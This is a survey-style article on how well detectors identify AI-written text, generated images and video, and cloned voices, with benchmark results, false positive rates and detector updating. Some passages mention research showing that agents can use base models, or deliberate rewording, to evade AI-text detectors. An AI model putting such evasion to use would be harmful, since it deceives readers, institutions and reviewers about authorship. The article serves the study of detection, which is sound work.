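A detector that misses most AI texts can still be right about most of the texts it flags. Suppose a journal publisher screens a million abstracts, 1% of which are Muse-Glimmer rewrites. At the measured rates, Pangram would correctly flag about 2,000 and wrongly flag about 200, so 91% of its flags would be right. The figure was only 16% for the hypothetical image platform's detector, which caught far more fakes but had a 5% false positive rate. Pangram's 91% is uncertain because one error in 5,000 is compatible with an actual false positive rate as high as 0.11%, at which only 65% of its flags would be right.

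Nakajima and Mizuno found that four free detectors, including Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT, missed more than two-thirds of every generator's rewrites at a false positive rate of 1%.

Chatbots have quickly become better detectors. On a sample of 860 documents, accuracy at judging who wrote the prose rose from 55% for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to 94% for Claude Fable 5.2. Some of the public datasets may have been in the chatbots' training data, so Desai and colleagues also tested them on 200 stories from after the training cutoffs. Accuracy was at most 3.4% lower than on the older fiction. Unlike Pangram, chatbots can also quote the passages they base a verdict on.

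All of these tests used texts whose origin the researchers knew or could reasonably assume. Detectors disagree more outside such tests. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared GPTZero with an earlier version of Pangram on 1,000 newspaper articles, though it is not known which detector was right when they disagreed. GPTZero judged 108 of the 500 articles that Pangram had labelled AI to be human, and 10 of the 500 that Pangram had labelled human to be at least partly AI.

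### Readers who know the style

Most people do little better than chance at detecting AI text, but those who work with chatbots every day can be excellent at it. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) hired nine freelancers to judge English non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words, half of them written by people. The four freelancers who rarely or never used chatbots for writing caught 57% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged about 52% of the human ones. On average, they rated their confidence at 4 out of 5.

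Without training or feedback, five people who often used chatbots for writing caught 93% of the AI-written articles in a test and wrongly flagged about 4% of the human-written ones. They then judged 300 articles by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1-pro and human journalists, and their majority vote was wrong on one.

The inexperienced readers treated any fancy word as a sign of AI, while the experts knew which words chatbots overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial". The experts also noticed formulaic structure and vaguely optimistic conclusions. People make more grammatical mistakes than chatbots, but the inexperienced readers expected the opposite.

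A single expert is much less dependable than the vote of all five. One of them relied too heavily on signs of informality and so caught only 17% of o1-pro's articles. Paying five readers $2 each is also far too expensive for a social media platform, although a prize jury or a disciplinary panel could afford it.

### Short posts

A perplexity score is an average over tokens, so it is noisier for short texts. If tokens were independent, the score of a 30-token post would be about four times as noisy as that of a 500-token essay. Short posts also leave little room for the structural habits that expert readers notice.

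In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on posts averaging about 150 characters. They collected 73,521 real messages in 17 languages from Reddit and Telegram, then had two open models write replies at the same points in the discussions, imitating the users who had actually replied there.

General detectors did poorly. Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC ranged from 0.565 in Chinese to 0.749 in Russian, with English at 0.623. Across all languages, its AUROC was 0.62 for posts of up to 50 characters and 0.78 for those longer than 150. It was 0.63 on text from a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters and 0.74 on text from a Gemma model with 8 billion. All nine detectors in the study did worse on the larger model, though size may not be the only cause, because the two models come from different companies.

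Classifiers trained on these imitations reached an AUROC of 0.97 on new users from the same dataset. On posts from real Twitter bots, which were not in the training data, the best classifier reached only 0.72. Averaging scores across all of an account's posts raised the best result to 0.99, and 20 posts per account were enough for about 0.97. Chakraborty and colleagues' counting argument implies this gain when many samples come from one source. The Twitter bots were easy targets, however. Researchers had found them because they revealed themselves as bots, and their posts predate the current generation of models.

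Trokhymovych and colleagues didn't test commercial detectors, which may do better. Jabarian and Imas tested several on passages of under 50 words. Pangram stayed mostly accurate, though its false positive rate rose to 2.5% on restaurant reviews. GPTZero missed between 10% and 44% of the snippets by Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, depending on the genre, and Originality.ai returned no score for some snippets.

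### Edited text and mixed drafts

Text written by both a person and a model contains weaker evidence of AI use, and people disagree about how to label it. Many public datasets label a text as AI prose if a model has edited it at all. In one of them, the lightest edits change a median of 2% of the words. Pangram applies its "AI-assisted" label only above a certain amount of editing. Because the definitions differ, Desai and colleagues didn't score Pangram on human texts that a model had rewritten or polished. The best chatbots labelled 77% to 81% of these texts as AI prose, compared with 96% to 99% of the fully AI ones. Some of the texts they didn't label as AI prose would count as correct under Pangram's definition.

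*Operation-Guided Progressive Human-to-AI Text Transformation Benchmark for Multi-Granularity AI-Text Detection* (2026) follows drafts as a model takes over more and more of the writing. Claude Haiku, used as a detector, was 92% accurate on untouched news drafts and 27% at the last step. On scientific abstracts, its accuracy rose from 53% to 72%, so one threshold evidently doesn't suit both genres.

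Pangram and GPTZero both offer a "mixed" label for such cases, but acting on it can produce more false positives. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found very low false positive rates for both detectors when only the "AI" label counted. Also counting "mixed" labels and low-confidence verdicts raised GPTZero's rate about tenfold. An institution that bans only fully AI-written work can use a cautious setting. One that allows a chatbot to fix the grammar but not to rewrite the argument needs a distinction that detectors can't yet make reliably, which is why *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews* calls such rules unenforceable.

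### Habits from later training

Developers make a chatbot in two stages. First they train a language model to predict the next token in an enormous collection of mostly human text, which pushes its output towards the distribution of human writing. Then, in post-training, they use example answers and ratings to turn it into a helpful assistant, which shifts its output towards a narrower range of answers that they prefer.

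*Agents Can Use Base Models to Evade AI Detection* (Dhingra and Pruthi, 2026) suggests that detectors mainly pick up statistical traces of the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. If so, the argument that better training must drive the total variation distance between human and model text to zero applies to the raw model, not to the assistant people use.

Several findings fit the hypothesis. When Desai and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5.5 which company's model had written a text, it was right for 98% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. All three companies first train their models on vast amounts of human writing, so such consistent differences probably come largely from what they do afterwards. The models' habits also go beyond vocabulary. *SlopShape* (Madler, 2026) compared company blog posts with AI versions using only structural features, such as the order of the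 points and the kind of evidence. A classifier scored 97.0 out of 100 on a measure that balances false positives and false negatives, and 96.1 after the models had reworded their own posts. Madler works for a marketing firm, and the test covered only five generators and one genre.

These results don't prove that post-training is the cause, since the raw models and the assistants also differ in size, data and prompts. But if it is, detectability depends on the style a developer chooses for its assistant. A much more capable assistant could remain easy to detect if its developer kept the house style, while changing that style could make even a weaker one hard to detect. Style can shift within one company's line of models. Claude Fable 5.2 correctly attributed 93% of texts by Kimi K2.5 to its developer, Moonshot, but attributed at least 89% of texts by the later Kimi K3 to Anthropic. Desai and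 colleagues think Moonshot may have trained K3 on Claude's output.

AI developers have a commercial reason to change their models' writing style, because many readers dislike it. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) describes one attempt. Epoch's imitation test suggests that AI text would be even harder to detect if assistants wrote in each user's own voice. Detector developers could retrain on the new output, but it would contain fewer signs of AI authorship.

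Studies by Jabarian and Imas and by Dhingra and Pruthi both found that deliberate evasion can already defeat leading commercial detectors.

### False accusations

The best-known evidence of unfairness is a 2023 study, cited by Hans and colleagues, in which commercial detectors wrongly flagged 48% to 76% of English-test essays by non-native speakers. Detectors that rely on perplexity could make this error because writers with a limited vocabulary choose more predictable words. The same weakness affects famous texts that models have memorised. In 2023, several news outlets reported that detectors had flagged the US Constitution as AI-generated.

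Developers reply that their newer products are different. In *All About False Positives in AI Detectors* (2025), Bradley Emi of Pangram calls minimising false positives one of the most important parts of the company's work and claims that Pangram has the lowest rate in the industry. The large tests support Pangram's claim, but not every product did as well. Originality.ai wrongly flagged 10% of Epoch's fiction passages, all of which predate ChatGPT.

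A low average false positive rate is also less reassuring for some writers than for others. Epoch tested writing by established writers, and Nakajima and Mizuno tested writing that had been through a leading journal's editorial process. Desai and colleagues included student essays but left out all non-English texts when they measured false positives. Garland's limits imply that a detector could have a false positive rate near zero across such collections and still have a high rate for a small group whose prose resembles a chatbot's.

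Institutions are already acting on detectors' results. Nakajima and Mizuno report that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, screened its position paper track with Pangram in 2026 and rejected 178 submissions without review, 18.4% of the total. That implies about 970 submissions. If all of them had been human-written, the expected number of false flags would be less than one at the error rate measured on PNAS abstracts, and about ten at a 1% rate. False positives are therefore unlikely to account for many of the rejections, unless position papers are much harder to judge than abstracts. This does not establish how much AI help each author had, or what kind.

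An accusation of AI use can do damage before anyone checks it. In May 2026, critics accused a contender for the Commonwealth Short Story Prize of using AI. *Granta*, the magazine that published the story, asked Claude whether AI had written it and was widely mocked for doing so. The accusation didn't stand, and the story won the overall prize. Desai and colleagues argue that the magazine was "just a few months early", given how well the latest chatbots do at this task.

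Fear of being wrongly flagged also changes how honest people write. According to Creo and Ranganath, some students add typos, simplify their prose or run their own work through tools marketed as making it look more human.

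## Detecting generated images, video and voices

Published video detectors do much worse on recent generators than the best text detectors do on recent chatbots, even though a video holds far more potential evidence than an essay. A five-second video at 1280 × 720 pixels and 24 frames a second contains about 110 million pixels. But most video detectors were trained on older and quite different fakes, and many of the traces they rely on disappear when people share a video online.

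### What detectors look for

Some detectors look for frequency patterns. Any image is a sum of waves, from slow changes in brightness across the whole picture to patterns that alternate from one pixel to the next. Many generators start with a small grid of numbers and enlarge it in steps, which can leave a faint pattern that repeats every few pixels. People can't see it, but it appears as a spike when a program measures the strength of each wave. Cameras leave regular patterns too, because most sensors record only one colour at each pixel and software fills in the other two.

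Other detectors measure reconstruction error. Many image generators first produce a compressed version of the picture, then use a network called a decoder to turn it into pixels. A detector can compress an image with the matching encoder, decode it again and compare the result with the original. A generated image comes back almost unchanged because the same decoder produced it. A photograph tends to lose fine detail that the decoder can't reproduce. The method works best when the detector has the generator's decoder or a similar one. It can also mistake a photograph of a clear sky for a fake, since there is little detail to lose.

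In video, detectors can also look for inconsistencies between frames. Each frame of a generated clip may look right on its own, even though a shirt button drifts or an earring changes shape as the speaker's head turns. Programs can find subtler signs by measuring how much each frame differs from the last and how abruptly that difference changes. These measurements have typical values in real footage because real objects have momentum and real cameras shake.

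Many recent detectors build on a large pretrained vision model, which has learned from a huge collection of pictures or videos to represent each one as a list of numbers, called features. A developer trains a small classifier on the features of labelled real and fake examples, or adjusts the whole model. This takes far fewer examples than training a detector from scratch. But, as with text, the classifier may learn differences that have little to do with how the fakes were made.

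### What compression and resizing remove

Suppose a generator leaves a pattern in which neighbouring pixels alternate between brightness values of 100 and 102. If a website halves the width of the image by averaging each pair of pixels, every value becomes 101 and the pattern is gone.

Compression has a similar effect. The JPEG format divides a picture into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, expresses each block as a sum of waves, and rounds the strength of each wave. It generally rounds the finest waves most coarsely, because people barely notice the loss. A wave with a strength of 3 becomes zero when rounded to the nearest multiple of 10. Video formats also store most frames as changes from other frames, which can smooth out a generator's flicker or introduce new errors into genuine footage.

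Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, measured the damage. They took 150 real clips of wars, disasters and other major events, along with matching fakes from nine generators, and put them all through the kind of processing that happens as a video spreads. They then tested detectors that other researchers had built by fine-tuning multimodal models, which handle both images and text:

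| Processing | Fakes caught, average of five detector set-ups |
|---|---|
| None | 46.0% |
| Conversion between video formats | 29.9% |
| Conversion and a news badge | 14.0% |
| Conversion and half the width and height | 7.9% |
| All of these and a lower frame rate | 1.4% |

Lost traces can't explain the whole decline. The news badge covers only a little of the picture, yet it halved the share of fakes the detectors caught and also made them more likely to call genuine clips real. The detectors may have learned to associate such badges with real news.

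Seven more conventional detectors performed close to chance even before processing, and their average AUROC fell from 0.514 to 0.473 with all the processing applied. One of them improved slightly, from 0.599 to 0.623. Such processing can happen to help a flawed detector, even though it can't add evidence.

### People and machines on the same clips

*DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) offers the most direct comparison of people and detectors on recent video. Its 271 real clips each show one person speaking, in a casual video, an official statement or a studio interview. A Gemini model wrote a description of each clip, and seven video generators made 2,420 synthetic counterparts. The four commercial generators worked from the description alone. The three open-source generators made one version from the description and another from the first frame of the real clip. Every clip lasted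 five seconds, had the same resolution and contained no sound or overlaid text, which removed several easy clues.

About 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, judged samples of these clips mixed with clips from two older collections. They correctly identified 52.6% of the DF26 fakes and 76.0% of the real clips. In the older collections, they identified 74.5% and 69.8% of the fakes, and about the same share of real clips as in DF26.

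The volunteers tested by Shykula and colleagues did better than the paper's description, "near chance", suggests. They caught 52.6% of the fake clips and called 24.0% of the real ones fake. Someone who called 24.0% of all clips fake at random would have caught only about 24.0% of the fakes. The volunteers' two error rates correspond to an AUROC of about 0.64, and only one of the nine detectors in the study did better.

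Those nine had all learned from FaceForensics++, a 2019 dataset of videos in which software had altered people's faces. Their AUROCs on one of the older collections, Celeb-DF++, ranged from 0.756 to 0.943. On DF26 they ranged from 0.440 to 0.697. The averages hide large differences between generators:

| Generator | Made from | Fakes people recognised | Average AUROC of nine detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
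| Grok Imagine 1.0 | Description | 76.5% | 0.37 |
| Wan 2.6 | Description | 75.2% | 0.65 |
| Kling 3.0 | Description | 58.5% | 0.55 |
| Wan 2.2 | Description | 52.1% | 0.51 |
| Veo 3.1 | Description | 47.5% | 0.40 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | First frame | 46.0% | 0.51 |
| LTX 2.3 | Description | 45.4% | 0.52 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | Description | 42.7% | 0.74 |
| Wan 2.2 | First frame | 33.6% | 0.67 |
| LTX 2.3 | First frame | 25.2% | 0.72 |

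People could barely distinguish real clips from those that LTX 2.3 made from a first frame, which they called fake only slightly more often. Yet these clips were among the easier ones for detectors, three of which scored about 0.8 or higher on them. People caught three-quarters of Grok Imagine's clips, but eight of the nine detectors scored below 0.5 on those. The detectors evidently use traces that people can't see, and miss mistakes that people find obvious.

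One detector had an AUROC of 0.136 on Grok Imagine, well below the 0.5 expected from chance. It usually rated the fakes as more genuine than the real clips, so reversing its scores would give an AUROC of 0.864. The clips therefore contained usable evidence, but training on old face swaps had led the detector to score signs of fakery as signs of authenticity. The same detector scored 0.688 on clips that HunyuanVideo made from descriptions, so a user who didn't know which generator had made a clip wouldn't know whether to reverse the score.

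### Retraining on a single generator

Shykula and colleagues then tested whether newer training data would fix the problem. They took the design of the best detector, GenD-PE, which builds on a pretrained vision model, and trained it afresh on official-statement videos. All the fakes in each training set came from one open-source generator working from first frames. This was very little data, as DF26 has only 71 real official statements. They tested the retrained detector on casual videos and studio interviews, with these AUROCs:

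| Source of training fakes | Grok Imagine 1.0 | Veo 3.1 | Wan 2.6 | Kling 3.0 | Average, all generators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceForensics++ (original) | 0.665 | 0.766 | 0.883 | 0.710 | 0.760 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 0.968 | 0.956 | 0.931 | 0.699 | 0.823 |
| Wan 2.2 | 0.885 | 0.805 | 0.878 | 0.506 | 0.766 |
| LTX 2.3 | 0.747 | 0.730 | 0.743 | 0.655 | 0.723 |

The HunyuanVideo version reached at least 0.931 on three of the four commercial generators, though its training data included no output from any of them. This is good evidence that much of the original failure came from outdated training data, and it suggests that different companies' generators leave some of the same traces.

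Not every generator leaves those traces, however. The same version scored 0.699 on Kling, slightly worse than before retraining. Its score also fell from 0.865 to 0.670 on the clips LTX made from first frames, which were the ones people couldn't tell from real footage. Training on Wan barely changed the average, and training on LTX lowered it. A developer choosing one of the three generators in advance would have had no obvious reason to pick HunyuanVideo. Training on fakes from several generators might work better, but the experiment didn't include that.

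### Fake videos of real crises

Liang and colleagues' full benchmark, RA-Bench, tests detectors on a wider range of videos than speeches. It has 1,830 real clips of events such as floods, battles and rocket launches. Nine generators produced 16,056 fake continuations, each from a real clip's first frame and a written description. A person spreading false news could use the same method to turn a real photograph of a disaster into a video of something that never happened.

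The seven conventional detectors had scored between 0.676 and 0.986 on earlier benchmarks, but on RA-Bench their average for each generator ranged from 0.439 to 0.573. At a 5% false positive rate, they caught between 2.8% and 7.5% of the fakes on average, which is hardly better than flagging at random.

General-purpose AI models, when asked whether a video was real, did slightly better. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of them, was right about 63% of the time on an equal mix of real and fake clips. GPT-5.5 recognised more than 99% of the real clips but caught at most 4.4% of the fakes. When Liang and colleagues asked it for a rating instead of a verdict, its AUROC was 0.621, so its ratings contained some information that its verdicts didn't. Google and OpenAI have since released newer models, and newer chatbots are much better at detecting generated text, so these figures may be out of date.

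The best-looking results came from Skyra, a multimodal model fine-tuned to detect AI video, but they depended partly on the timestamp it normally receives with each frame. One version caught 33.8% of Wan 2.2's fakes when their lengths varied and 96.4% when they all lasted about five seconds. When Liang and colleagues replaced the timestamps with frame numbers and left the images unchanged, that version's average accuracy across the generators, on equal numbers of real and fake clips, fell from 68.5% to 54.4%. In Skyra's training data, ending at exactly five seconds was correlated with whether a clip was real or fake, so the model had probably learned to use the timestamps to tell them apart.

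Twenty human reviewers recognised 60.3% of the fakes and mistook 22.8% of the real clips for fakes. They caught 75.8% of the fakes from the generator OmniWeaving but 40.7% of those from Seedance 2.0. Liang and colleagues also collected 633 fakes that five out of five reviewers had judged real. Gemini caught 34.3% of these, compared with 49.9% of an ordinary selection of fakes from the same generators. The conventional detectors' average AUROC barely changed, from 0.495 to 0.475.

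This seems to conflict with DF26, where some of the hardest clips for people were easy for machines. One possible explanation is that Gemini, like people, relies mostly on visible mistakes, whereas specialised detectors use invisible traces. RA-Bench can't settle this because its conventional detectors were too weak to show much difference either way.

### Still images from 291 generators

The same problem affects still images. Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How well are open sourced AI-generated image detection models out-of-the-box*, tested 16 published detection methods, some in several versions, on 12 datasets with images from 291 generators. They used each detector as released, with no retraining and a threshold of 0.5, because this is what most users do.

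The best method, Community-Forensics, averaged 75.0% accuracy across the datasets, or 78.0% with two of its released versions left out. The worst, CNNSpot, averaged 37.5%. Rankings changed so much between datasets that success on one was often a poor predictor of success on another. One method, SAFE, correctly classified 99.8% of the images in one dataset and 3.2% in another.

Training data often mattered more than the detector's design. Ren and colleagues compared three versions of one detector that differed only in the images used to train them. All three were at least 98% accurate on an easy dataset, but their scores on a varied collection of newer images spanned about 50 percentage points. Images from the newest commercial generators were especially hard to detect. On average, detectors correctly classified 18% of images from Adobe's Firefly v4 and 24% from Midjourney v7, compared with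 87% from ProGAN, an early GAN. Frequency-based methods were mostly mediocre. Ren and colleagues suspect that commercial companies process their images in ways that remove the patterns detectors look for.

Some of these failures come from the threshold rather than from an inability to tell the images apart. In several cases a detector had an AUROC above 0.8 but an accuracy below 50%, because it scored fakes higher than real images but still below the 0.5 threshold. A user with a labelled sample of the images to be checked could fix this by choosing a better threshold, but someone facing fakes from unknown sources wouldn't have such a sample.

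*VendorBench-100* found a similar gap between ranking and verdicts among 36 detectors, including the commercial ones that DF26, RA-Bench and Ren's team left out. The commercial products had the best median performance, followed by general-purpose AI models and then open-source detectors. The results of the other tests may therefore not apply to commercial products, one of which was also far ahead of the free detectors for text. However, the benchmark contains only 79 fakes and 21 real images, so one false alarm changes a detector's false positive rate by almost five percentage points. No test of commercial video detectors is nearly as large as the best tests of text detectors.

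### What the benchmarks measure

If detectors do well on older benchmarks and badly elsewhere, the benchmarks may be too easy. Pagon, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?*, tested this with a deliberately simple detector. They took pretrained general-purpose video, image and speech models that had not been trained to recognise fakes, and left them unchanged. They then trained a linear classifier on the models' features, which are the numbers a model computes from its input. The classifier multiplies each feature by a fixed weight, adds the results and compares the total with a threshold.

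| Benchmark | Measure | Simple classifier | Best specialised detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIGVDBench (generated video) | AUROC, higher is better | 0.885 | 0.898 |
| Celeb-DF++ (altered faces) | AUROC, higher is better | 0.797 | 0.830 |
| ASVspoof 2019 (synthetic speech) | Equal error rate, lower is better | 4.8% | 4.0% |

The equal error rate is a detector's error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes it misses equals the share of genuine items it wrongly flags. On the video benchmark, the simple classifier beat eight of the ten best specialised detectors, even though all the fakes in its training data came from one generator.

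Pagon and colleagues also found that the classifier did best on generators whose output had features closer to those of the training fakes than to those of the real examples. A benchmark can therefore include dozens of generators, many of which test much the same thing.

They conclude that high scores on these benchmarks are weak evidence that a detector has learned anything specific to fakes. The scores might instead show that general features are a good basis for detection, as GenD-PE's success after retraining shows they sometimes are. But a simple classifier's success on one benchmark may not carry over to the next. UnivFD, an older detector of this kind, scored 0.899 on one of the earlier video benchmarks and between 0.327 and 0.512 on the generators in RA-Bench. Pagon's group sensibly recommends that benchmark builders first try a simple classifier, then test specialised detectors on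 the cases it gets wrong.

### Cloned voices

A voice-cloning program typically summarises a recording of the speaker as a list of numbers and combines it with written text to produce a plan of the sound. A network called a vocoder then turns this plan into audio. Early vocoders left buzzing and unnatural frequencies, which newer ones have largely removed. Sun, Yang and Lyu (2026), in *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection*, therefore recommend that detectors also analyse how people physically produce speech. A clone may drift towards an average voice, pronounce rare words in the wrong accent, or lack the speaker's habit of drawing out the ends of phrases.

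Sun and colleagues consider voice detection less advanced than image and video detection. Detecting generated voices is even harder over the phone because traditional lines discard sound above about 3,400 hertz, along with any traces of synthesis it contains.

Detection rates can vary widely between voice generators. Pagon's simple classifier, trained on the 2019 speech dataset, caught an average of 88.8% of the English clips from 84 text-to-speech systems. It caught every clip from several systems but only 52.0% from Microsoft's VibeVoice and 39.2% from DeepGram. The test contained no genuine recordings, so the classifier's false positive rate on comparable real speech is unknown.

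How well people detect fake voices depends on the task as well as the generator. In a 2023 experiment that Sun and colleagues describe, listeners caught about 73% of fake recordings, and hearing examples beforehand helped only slightly. In a 2025 study of clones from a commercial product, listeners were right about 60% of the time. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) used 16 excerpts from simulated scam calls, and its participants did worse than chance on average. They treated hesitations, pauses and emotion as signs of a human speaker, but current systems can imitate all three. With only 16 excerpts, a few misleading ones could have pulled the average down, so the result doesn't show that people would do better by reversing their judgements.

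A cloned voice can sound human without sounding like the person it copies. In *VIPBench*, Tang and Groh (2026) asked 1,290 listeners whether pairs of recordings came from the same speaker, using the voices of 100 public figures. When one recording was real and the other was a clone of the same person, listeners answered that they came from different people 41% of the time. Some of those answers reflect ordinary human error, since listeners can also mistake two real recordings of one person for different speakers. A relative who receives a panicked call may listen less carefully than a volunteer comparing two clips.

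### Hany Farid's assessment

Farid, the deepfake specialist, said that deepfakes have become good enough to evade tools he created, according to Iowa Public Radio's *He's trained in spotting deepfakes* (2026). PYMNTS's *Deepfakes Leave Digital Forensics Expert Doubting His Abilities* (2026), which summarises a New York Times profile, reports that he has also begun to fail his own perception tests.

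Farid's analysis doesn't rely only on his eyesight, however. In an essay based on an interview and reposted by technewsforg33ks (2026), he said that ordinary people can't reliably identify fakes but that experts with computational tools still can. Farid has a commercial interest in that claim because he co-founded GetReal, a digital forensics company. The claim is still compatible with the radio report, since a fake that evades one program may fail another check, such as an examination of its shadows, its sound or the account of where it came from.

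Such an investigation takes time. PYMNTS reports that Farid told students that he remained confident in his abilities but that the average social media post has a half-life of less than 90 seconds. "Within 20 minutes, the whole ballgame's basically over," he said. A court can wait days for a careful analysis, and a newsroom can sometimes hold a story or ask for a signed camera file. But a platform that wants to label a video before most people see it has to rely on automatic detectors like those in these tests.

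## How detectors fare as new generators appear

A platform's detector stays in service while companies keep releasing generators that its developers had no chance to study.

### Fakes posted on X from 2023 to 2025

The clearest record of decline comes from misinformation on the social network X, where users can attach corrections called Community Notes to misleading posts. Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026), in *The Synthetic Media Shift*, used these notes to collect 10,866 AI-generated images posted between 2023 and 2025. For comparison, they took an equal number of real images from the same years that people had posted with misleading captions. They then ran three specialised detectors and three general-purpose AI models on the whole collection, without retraining any of them. Results for four of the six:

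| System | Fakes caught, early 2023 | Fakes caught, late 2025 | Genuine images wrongly flagged, all years |
|---|---|---|---|
| RINE (specialised) | 74.7% | 39.3% | 30.5% |
| B-Free (specialised) | 70.7% | 41.7% | 27.8% |
| Gemma 3 (general-purpose) | 82.2% | 62.2% | 31.0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (general-purpose) | 61.1% | 45.7% | 21.2% |

False positive rates changed little over the period, so almost all of the decline came from detectors missing more fakes. By late 2025, RINE flagged 39% of the fakes and roughly 30% of the genuine images, so a flag from it was very weak evidence that an image was fake.

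Chrysidis and colleagues tested a single fixed version of each detector on older and newer images. B-Free, published in 2025, still missed most of the fakes from the second half of that year. A detector can already be out of date when it comes out, because its developers had to collect the training images earlier.

Chrysidis and colleagues sorted the images by searching the notes for keywords and running a Gemma 3 model on each post and its note. In a sample they checked by hand, they agreed with 91% of the "AI-generated" labels for images. Some of the missed fakes may therefore be real photographs, but labelling would have had to get much worse over time to explain a 35-point drop. Gemma's score as a detector needs more caution because a Gemma model helped assign the labels. The collection also leaves out fakes that nobody noticed, and the kinds of fakes people post may have changed along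 with the generators.

### Simulations in release order

Fontana, Diko and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Deepfake Detection*, simulated almost seven years of updating a detector. They put six datasets in order of release, from face-swapped videos in 2018 to images made with Stable Diffusion in 2024. Each simulated month, they trained the detector on a small sample, drawn mostly from the most recent datasets. Whenever a new dataset arrived, they measured the detector's AUROC on the datasets released so far and on those still to come. They ran more than 600 simulations, using four small models and eight ways of updating them.

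The best combination ended with an AUROC of 0.932 across the six datasets, not far below the 0.960 that the same model reached when trained on all of them at once. But on future datasets, average AUROCs stayed close to 0.5 for every method. The highest AUROC on the next dataset in any simulation was 0.594.

Fontana and colleagues conclude that every generator leaves a unique signature that doesn't help detect the next one, but their own data give a reason to doubt this. The last two datasets both contain images from Stable Diffusion 1.4, yet detectors trained on the first still did poorly on the second, so some other difference between the datasets must have contributed to the poor results. The earlier datasets move from swapped faces to wholly generated pictures, which changes the task as well as the generator. The detection models were also small enough to run on a phone.

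A larger test gave a much better result. In *Generalized Design Choices for Deepfake Detectors* (2025), Pellegrini, Pandolfini and colleagues divided 36 image generators released between 2017 and 2024 into groups of four. They trained detectors on each group and all earlier ones, then tested them on the next group, after degrading the images much as social media platforms do. The average AUROC on the next group ranged from 0.851 to 0.946, depending on which of four pretrained models they used. DINOv2, a large vision model trained on unlabelled images, scored highest, and training it for longer on images compressed up to three times raised its average to 0.974.

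A detector built on a good pretrained model and trained on images from many past generators can usually detect images from the next few generators, at least when all of them make whole images. The DF26 retraining experiment on video had mixed results.

### FOX and its training data

FOX, a detector built on DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, has the best recent result for still images (Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and colleagues, 2026, *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations*). FOX's mean AUROC was 0.948 on 21 generators released after June 2024 and 0.934 on the 14 of them released after December 2024. Four other detectors, retrained on the same data, scored between 0.825 and 0.888 on those 14.

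These dates are when other researchers announced and then released Chameleon, a collection of images that Giakoumoglou and colleagues used to choose the best version of their detector. They are not the cutoff of FOX's training data. That data contained 360,000 fakes, 98.4% of them from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and the rest from ICEdit and OpenAI's GPT-Image-1. Google introduced Gemini 2.0 Flash in December 2024, so several of the 21 "newer" generators are older than it. None of the 21 appeared in the training data, though two of them, GPT-Image-1.5 and GPT-Image-2, are successors to GPT-Image-1, which did. FOX is therefore good evidence that a detector can work on generators it wasn't trained on, but weaker evidence that it can work on future ones.

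The detector did surprisingly well on other generators, given that it was trained almost entirely on one and that its training fakes were edited photographs, while most of the test images were generated from scratch. This was partly due to when training stopped. Every version of the detector scored at least 0.994 on held-out images like those in the training data, so these scores couldn't show which version would work best elsewhere. Giakoumoglou and colleagues instead chose the version that did best on Chameleon, which raised AUROC on five unseen older generators from 0.950 to 0.997. Further training had probably made the detector rely more on the quirks of Gemini's images and less on general signs of fakery.

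FOX failed on one generator, FLUX.2 Klein, where its AUROC was 0.536. On the other 13 released after December 2024, it averaged 0.965. That average is of limited use to someone who can't know in advance which generator will be the exception. Using a fixed threshold also lowered its accuracy, as it did for the detectors Ren's team tested. On images from GPT-Image-1.5, FOX had an AUROC of 0.949 but an accuracy of only 72.9% at a threshold of 0.5.

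FOX would probably do worse on X than on the 14 generators in Giakoumoglou and colleagues' results. The released version of B-Free averages 0.863 on those generators, but it missed 58% of the fakes in the late-2025 posts. FOX's drop might be smaller, because it held up better than its rivals when Giakoumoglou and colleagues compressed or shrank the images.

### How developers update a detector

The most thorough way to update a detector is to retrain it on images from every generator so far, which takes more computation with each release. Continuing to train the existing detector on images from only the new generators takes the least computation, but it can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which the adjustments for new fakes overwrite what the detector had learned about old ones. In experiments by Pellegrini and colleagues, this approach lowered one smaller model's AUROC on past generators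 from 0.920 to 0.821. DINOv2's AUROC fell less, from 0.993 to 0.962.

Continual learning methods add new knowledge to a detector while preserving the old. One method, replay, mixes stored images from earlier generators into each update. Another penalises changes to the internal settings that matter most for detecting earlier fakes. The best replay scheme that Pellegrini and colleagues tried stores fewer images from each generator as that generator ages. Over eight updates, it needed 43% of the computing that full retraining did, and its average AUROC on the next generators was only 0.009 lower.

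Fontana and colleagues report a far larger reduction, with full retraining taking about 155 times as much computing as an update. Much of the difference comes from the amount of data, since updates used at most 64,000 samples and full retraining used 5.8 million. But even full retraining took about 52 hours for one of their models on a single consumer graphics card, so computing is unlikely to be the main cause of delay for detectors of this size. Developers also have to notice the new generator, collect its images, check that the update hasn't raised the false positive rate, and get the new version to users.

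Newer methods try to shorten the collecting step by using very few images. *Fleet* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) starts with a detector trained on only two old generators. The detector divides each image's features among eight channels, some of which respond mainly to AI images and others mainly to non-AI ones. Realistic images from a new generator can activate the non-AI channels. Updating the detector with a few of these images steers them towards the AI channels, and a stored set of older images keeps it from forgetting what it learned before.

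Wang and colleagues tested this on 64 generators, adapting the detector to each one separately:

| Detector | Fakes caught | Genuine images wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PLM, no update | 76.6% | 0.2% |
| Fleet, 1 example of the new generator | 76.1% | 2.1% |
| Fleet, 5 examples | 84.2% | 2.5% |
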